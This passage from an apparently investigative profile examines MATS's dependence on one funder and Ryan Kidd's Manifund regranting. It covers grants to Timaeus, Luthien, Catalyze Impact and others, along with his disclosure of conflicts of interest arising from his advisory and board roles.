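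Thomas-Walters had suggested an easier study comparing past applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. Most of the data already exist, so there would be "no cohort disrupted", and none of Kidd's objections to a lottery applies. MATS would learn little about the very best fellows, who may account for most of the program's value, and it might need to pool its data with other programs to get a clear answer. The study would still be much better than a survey of alumni, and MATS could begin it now.

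### Depending on one funder

The gifts MATS lists on its website show that it relies heavily on Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of the money Coefficient Giving directs.

| Donor | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures | $4,042,029 | $20,011,710 |
| BERI | $1,500,000 | $450,000 |
| Founders Pledge | $584,000 | None listed |
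| Survival and Flourishing Fund | None listed | $289,000 |
| Others | $122,365 | $140,694 |
| Total cash gifts | $6,248,394 | $20,891,404 |

Their share rose from 65 percent in 2024 to 96 percent in 2025. The real increase was probably smaller, because BERI, the former fiscal sponsor, was probably passing on money from the same grantmaker in 2024. If all of BERI's payments that year came from that grantmaker, the 2024 share was 89 percent. All other donors together gave about $880,000 in 2025.

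AI companies have also donated computing credits and software access. MATS values Anthropic's 2024 gift at $35,000, Google's in 2025 at $100,000 and OpenAI's in 2026 at $120,000. These sums are too small to give the companies much leverage, and the companies' power to hire fellows probably matters more.

A critic of the founders post argued that AI safety nonprofits have no customers to correct them, so they end up following funders, AI companies and local prestige. The critic saw Coefficient Giving's outlook as close to Anthropic's and said a skeptic might see MATS as a charity that uses scarce donations to recruit and train staff for very rich companies.

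Kidd liked the comment and agreed that programs can easily drift toward the most prominent research agendas. His remedies were a wide range of mentors, a selection committee whose members disagree, rules for declaring conflicts of interest, and a culture in which people question their own views. These could well keep the research varied, but they would not help much if Coefficient Giving cut its grant. Kidd knows funders have this power, since he complained in the same post that grantmakers had sometimes deliberately held back young organizations. There is no public sign that Coefficient Giving has told MATS which mentors or fellows to choose.

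Coefficient Giving may have good reasons for its confidence. One of its staff wrote in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that surveys and interviews suggested past work of this kind had "large and predictable effects" on people now in the field. According to Kidd, it has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times, but it has never published the results. Other donors therefore can't check the evidence behind nearly all of MATS's funding.

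## Giving grants through Manifund and holding outside roles

Besides running MATS, Kidd has been a regrantor since 2023 at Manifund, a charitable funding platform, which means he has a budget of other people's money to grant at his own discretion. He also advises or helps govern several organizations in the field, and some of his grants have gone to them. Smith does not appear to make grants.

### How a regrant is made

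A donor first gives money to Manifund's charity and divides it among regrantors. A regrantor then finds a project through personal contacts or among the proposals posted on the site, and publishes the reasons for funding it. Manifund's staff check that the grant is genuine, legal and consistent with the charity's mission. If they approve it, the money goes to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it. When Manifund announced the program in 2023, it expected most grants to take less than two weeks.

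The recipient does not have to be a charity. According to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, the platform handles the grant agreement, bank transfer and fiscal sponsorship, so a regrantor can easily pay for a student's plane ticket or a few months of someone's independent research. Regrantors can't withdraw their budgets for themselves, and they were unpaid when the program began. Manifund asks donors to contribute 5 percent to its own costs, according to *Regranting in 2026* (2026).

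The first 14 regrantors had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. Kidd started with $50,000, then received about $250,000 in 2024, $100,000 in 2025 and $145,000 in 2026 up to early November.

### What Kidd has funded

Kidd says he looks for neglected AI safety work that does little to make AI more powerful. He also wants to fund democratic ways of monitoring and regulating dangerous technology, and protection against systemic risks such as AI accidents, pandemics and great-power war.

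His requests for proposals are more specific. They cover:

- funding for PhDs in AI safety, and a service that helps students choose a supervisor and topic
- critical reviews of the field's overall strategy, and surveys of what experts think about it
- long-term training for connectors outside academia
- community spaces outside the San Francisco Bay Area and London
- start-up incubators and new nonprofits

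His grants match some of these requests closely, especially the ones for incubators and community spaces. No project title suggests that he has paid for a PhD, although he gave $500 toward graduate school application fees.

On November 4, 2026, Kidd's public ledger listed 78 completed grants to 74 projects, totaling $491,705. The median grant was $5,000. He had received $556,700, including $545,600 in deposits from Manifund and $11,100 from people who gave through his profile. After the grants and a few dollars in tips, that leaves the $65,000 balance shown on the site.

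Kidd makes many small grants. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, he made 38 of the 146 grants in the cycle from April 2025 to June 2026 but gave only about 11 percent of the $2.0 million. His average grant was about a third the size of everyone else's. Even so, across all his grants, not just those in that cycle, the 22 of $10,000 or more make up 64 percent of the money he has given.

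The project titles give a rough idea of what the grants paid for. About a quarter of the money went to training, courses and local groups. Policy and advocacy received roughly $50,000, including $5,000 for PauseAI UK and $10,000 for a campaign for an AI treaty between the US and China. Media projects, including a documentary, a musical and a journalism center, received about $35,000. Ten grants, totaling less than $13,000, paid for travel to conferences. Most of the rest of the money went to research.

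The largest grant, $39,000, was for an online AI safety textbook. Kidd gave the minimum the project needed to go ahead, so that one of its authors could start full-time work immediately. He thought larger funders were unlikely to pay for it. The second largest was $25,000 to PIBBSS, now called PrincInt, which supports speculative research and brings academics from other fields into AI safety. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd wrote that such research might be critical if AI proves harder to make safe than he expects. He said he did not really know how to evaluate it and would rather defer to experts.

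Kidd gave $1,500 to a 2024 conference on AI, animals and digital minds. He estimated that a quarter of the sessions were about digital minds, so he paid a quarter of the $5,500 cost, rounded up. He did not want to fund the rest, partly because he thought aligning early transformative AI with the interests of nonhumans was a bad idea. Yet in November 2025 he gave $10,000 to a project called "CaML - AGI alignment to nonhumans". He may have changed his mind, or liked something about the project other than its stated goal.

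Kidd's most detailed published reasons are for grants he made between 2023 and early 2025. Manifund's summary of the later cycle quotes regrantors beside the largest projects, but it doesn't quote Kidd, who contributed to three of the top eight. A $5,000 grant needs less justification than the $200,000 Neel Nanda gave to one of the same projects. Still, the older write-ups are some of the best evidence of how Kidd makes decisions, and donors would lose out if he stopped writing explanations like these.

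### The grant that helped start Timaeus

Manifund considers Kidd's grant to Timaeus his most successful. Timaeus is a research group that started in 2023 with a six-month project on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Four regrantors gave it $143,000, its first research funding, including $20,000 from Kidd.

Evan Hubinger committed money first. Kidd and Rachel Weinberg then contributed based on Hubinger's funding and endorsement, according to Manifund, and Marcus Abramovitch was the fourth funder. Hubinger had mentored Timaeus co-founder Jesse Hoogland at MATS, and Timaeus listed Hubinger as an adviser when it launched.

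Kidd wrote that Hoogland had done impressive research at MATS and responded well to criticism. He thought the approach could make good use of physicists and mathematicians, and he wanted Australia, where much of the research would take place, to have a dedicated AI safety group. He admitted that he did not fully understand the research direction, even after reading several posts and watching several talks.

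Timing also mattered, because the founders had told Kidd they needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant, and larger funders seemed slower or more reluctant. Hoogland estimated the cost of one paper at $40,000, so Kidd funded half and encouraged other regrantors to fund the rest.

The research produced results fairly quickly. In 2024, Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* reported that the group and its collaborators could detect developmental stages in neural networks by estimating how complex a model is at each point in training. They had applied this measure to models with up to hundreds of millions of parameters. Adam Gleave, who helped fund this follow-up project, was impressed by the team but, like Kidd, did not understand the theory well enough to judge the approach.

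The fundraising success was much larger. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) lists $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in late 2023 and $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced it was merging into Resolution, a new organization with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest for AI safety so far.

Manifund credits Timaeus with 20 percent of that grant, or $32 million. Dividing this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023 gives a 53-fold return. By this method, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than Manifund's regranting budget to date, and Kidd's $20,000 would be worth about $1.1 million.

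These figures are weak evidence of how much good the grant did. They show that a large funder later valued the team highly, but not that its research has made AI safer. The 20 percent figure is a guess, and Manifund chose its most successful grant with hindsight, in a year when it was raising money for more regranting.

Kidd's share of the credit is also hard to work out. He provided 14 percent of the regrantors' money and about 3 percent of everything Timaeus raised in 2023. The 14 percent probably overstates his part in discovering the group, since Hubinger had already vouched for it. However, his public support may have brought in more than he gave. Manifund (2025) thought early comments from Hubinger and Kidd had likely helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But *Why self-fund your regranting* credits the published reasons of Hubinger, Abramovitch and Weinberg,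 and does not mention Kidd's.

Hoogland said the early support let Timaeus start months sooner, but that applies to the whole $143,000. Kidd can most safely be credited with backing an unproven group quickly, when it had an urgent use for the money, and probably with paying for about half a paper's worth of extra research.

The other successes that Manifund cites are even weaker evidence of Kidd's ability to spot projects. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* includes him among past regrantors whose grants looked good, and names Timaeus, AI 2027 and IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. He gave AI 2027 and IAPS $5,000 each. The AI 2027 team had already published its widely read forecast, and two other regrantors gave the team the same amount that month.

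Kidd's $20,000 grant to Luthien in April 2025, his largest of that cycle, has had a less clear result. Luthien's founder, Jai Dhyani, a former MATS fellow, wanted to build a working product from AI control, a set of methods for safely using AI systems that might not be trustworthy. Luthien produced a free, open-source platform, but it is unclear how many developers have used it. Dhyani now describes Luthien as earlier work and runs a new project, Separatrix.

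Outsiders can't judge two other grants. One, for $20,000 in 2024, went to a project that is no longer on the site. The other, for $10,000 in about July 2026, has no name in the ledger. Together they make up 6 percent of Kidd's giving, a noticeable gap in a program that promises to make every grant public.

### Boards and advisory posts

Kidd's most substantial outside role is at LISA, the London research centre and shared office that he and Smith co-founded. He says his role there began in 2023, and he still serves on the board.

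As of February 2026, Kidd's website listed five advisory posts without start dates. Other records show that he was advising Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organizations, by late 2023. He was advising AI Safety ANZ, a group for Australia and New Zealand, by late 2024, and Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE), which trains Black researchers for the field, by December 2025. The other two posts are at Pivotal Research, which runs a research fellowship, and Halcyon Futures, which backs new organizations. By October 2026, his forum profile listed a second board seat, apparently at Alignment Foundation, which he probably took up after February.

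Kidd has made grants to three of the organizations he advises, and he was already advising each one when he gave it money.

| Organization | Grants from Kidd | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catalyze Impact | $15,000 around the end of 2023 | Kidd described his unpaid role and his ties through MATS and LISA |
| AI Safety ANZ | $14,901 in late 2024 and $5,167 in early 2025 | Kidd described his unpaid role and his ties to the Australian community |
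| BASE | $10,000 in December 2025 and $5,000 in about August 2026 | The first proposal named Kidd as an adviser; no statement by Kidd is public |

These five grants total $50,068, about 10 percent of his giving.

### When Kidd funds people he knows

The Catalyze grant shows both the benefits and the problems. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* asked for up to $635,000, and Kidd funded three months of running costs while the founders looked for larger donors. He knew that many MATS fellows wanted to start organizations but lacked business experience and co-founders, and he had watched one of Catalyze's founders work as a fellow. A grantmaker without those contacts would have taken longer to learn this.

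Kidd also disclosed his ties in unusual detail. He noted that Catalyze hoped to use LISA's offices and that many of its participants would probably come from MATS. He added that funders might judge MATS by what its alumni achieved, so a successful incubator would help his own organization. But he also counted his own experience as an adviser among the reasons for confidence despite the founders' inexperience. It is hard for anyone to assess a project neutrally when their own help is part of the case for it, however honest they are about their role.

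The pilot ran in London on a smaller scale than originally planned. Eleven organizations took part, and Catalyze Impact thanked the staff of LISA's offices. Participants estimated that the pilot had brought their work as founders forward by about 11 months on average, although people who have just finished a program they liked may overestimate its effect. Before the pilot, Catalyze had spent the money it raised through Manifund mainly on salaries, so there is no sign that Kidd's grant went to LISA.

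Kidd then gave two of the pilot's graduates some of their first funding, $20,000 to Luthien and $10,000 to Coordinal Research. Both had founders who had been through MATS, so Kidd had also helped run the program that trained those founders, and had advised and funded the incubator that helped them start.

Kidd drew on his knowledge of Australia in making the two grants linked to AI Safety ANZ. One paid for a weekend course for Australians who could not leave work to study abroad, and the other for two months of office space in Sydney. Kidd, who is Australian, had visited several local conferences and knew that MATS had accepted about a dozen fellows from the country. He believed he understood the local talent better than other funders did, which seems likely. He also acknowledged the office's weaknesses, including the possibility that Sydney did not have enough strong researchers to fill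 it.

The disclosure is weaker for BASE. Its first proposal names Kidd as an adviser and shows that two of BASE's three founders had worked at MATS. The second proposal, *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research*, mentions the earlier $10,000 from Kidd but not his advisory role. Two other advisers declared their roles in comments on that proposal, and Kidd could easily have done the same.

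He has not always applied the same standard to MATS alumni either. In the Timaeus write-up, he mentioned that Hoogland had been a fellow but said this was not a conflict of interest. His later standard is better, because the point he made about Catalyze, that the success of alumni reflects well on MATS, applies just as much to Timaeus.

Manifund permits all of this. Austin Chen of Manifund wrote that regrantors can generally have conflicts of interest as long as they disclose them, and that Manifund would very likely support a regrantor who wanted to fund their own organization. MATS's conflict-of-interest policy covers decisions at MATS, but Kidd makes these grants in a personal capacity. In practice, the main checks are Manifund's screening and readers who look closely at his explanations.

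MATS itself has raised $290,323 on Manifund, mostly from two gifts of $150,000 and $80,000. This money passed through Kidd's account because he posted the MATS proposal, and the withdrawals match the donations to the dollar. Any grant from his own budget to MATS would also appear in that ledger as incoming money, but none of his grants has a matching entry, including the two with no named project. Kidd reported that donations had paid for 8.5 additional fellows in winter 2023–24 at $22,400 each, a total within a few hundred dollars of the first withdrawal.

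It is hard to judge how much influence these roles give Kidd together. He helps decide who enters the field through MATS, and can then fund alumni, advise the groups they start and recommend them to larger donors. Someone who made a poor impression on him, or never met him, may have fewer chances at several stages. A commenter on Manifund's 2023 announcement raised a similar concern, asking whether the platform was "just choosing regrantors from people you know and like". The complaint was about another regrantor, but it applies to any system that relies on personal networks.

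The grants alone probably do not concentrate much power. Half a million dollars over three years is much less than MATS now receives in one year, and Kidd has funded people well outside the usual centers, including groups in Nepal and New Zealand. His recommendations may matter more than his money, especially when other funders treat them as independent evidence. When he supports a MATS alumnus or an organization he advises, those funders should give less weight to his endorsement and more to the specific facts he reports.

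Kidd spoke most frankly about these incentives when he offered to help fund a public analysis of AI safety organizations' impact. He listed his roles at MATS, LISA, Catalyze and AI Safety ANZ, and added that his future as a regrantor probably depended on the success of projects he had funded. To reduce the conflict of interest, he offered only part of the money and asked the analyst to publish the key results so that others could check them. That offer is not among his completed grants.
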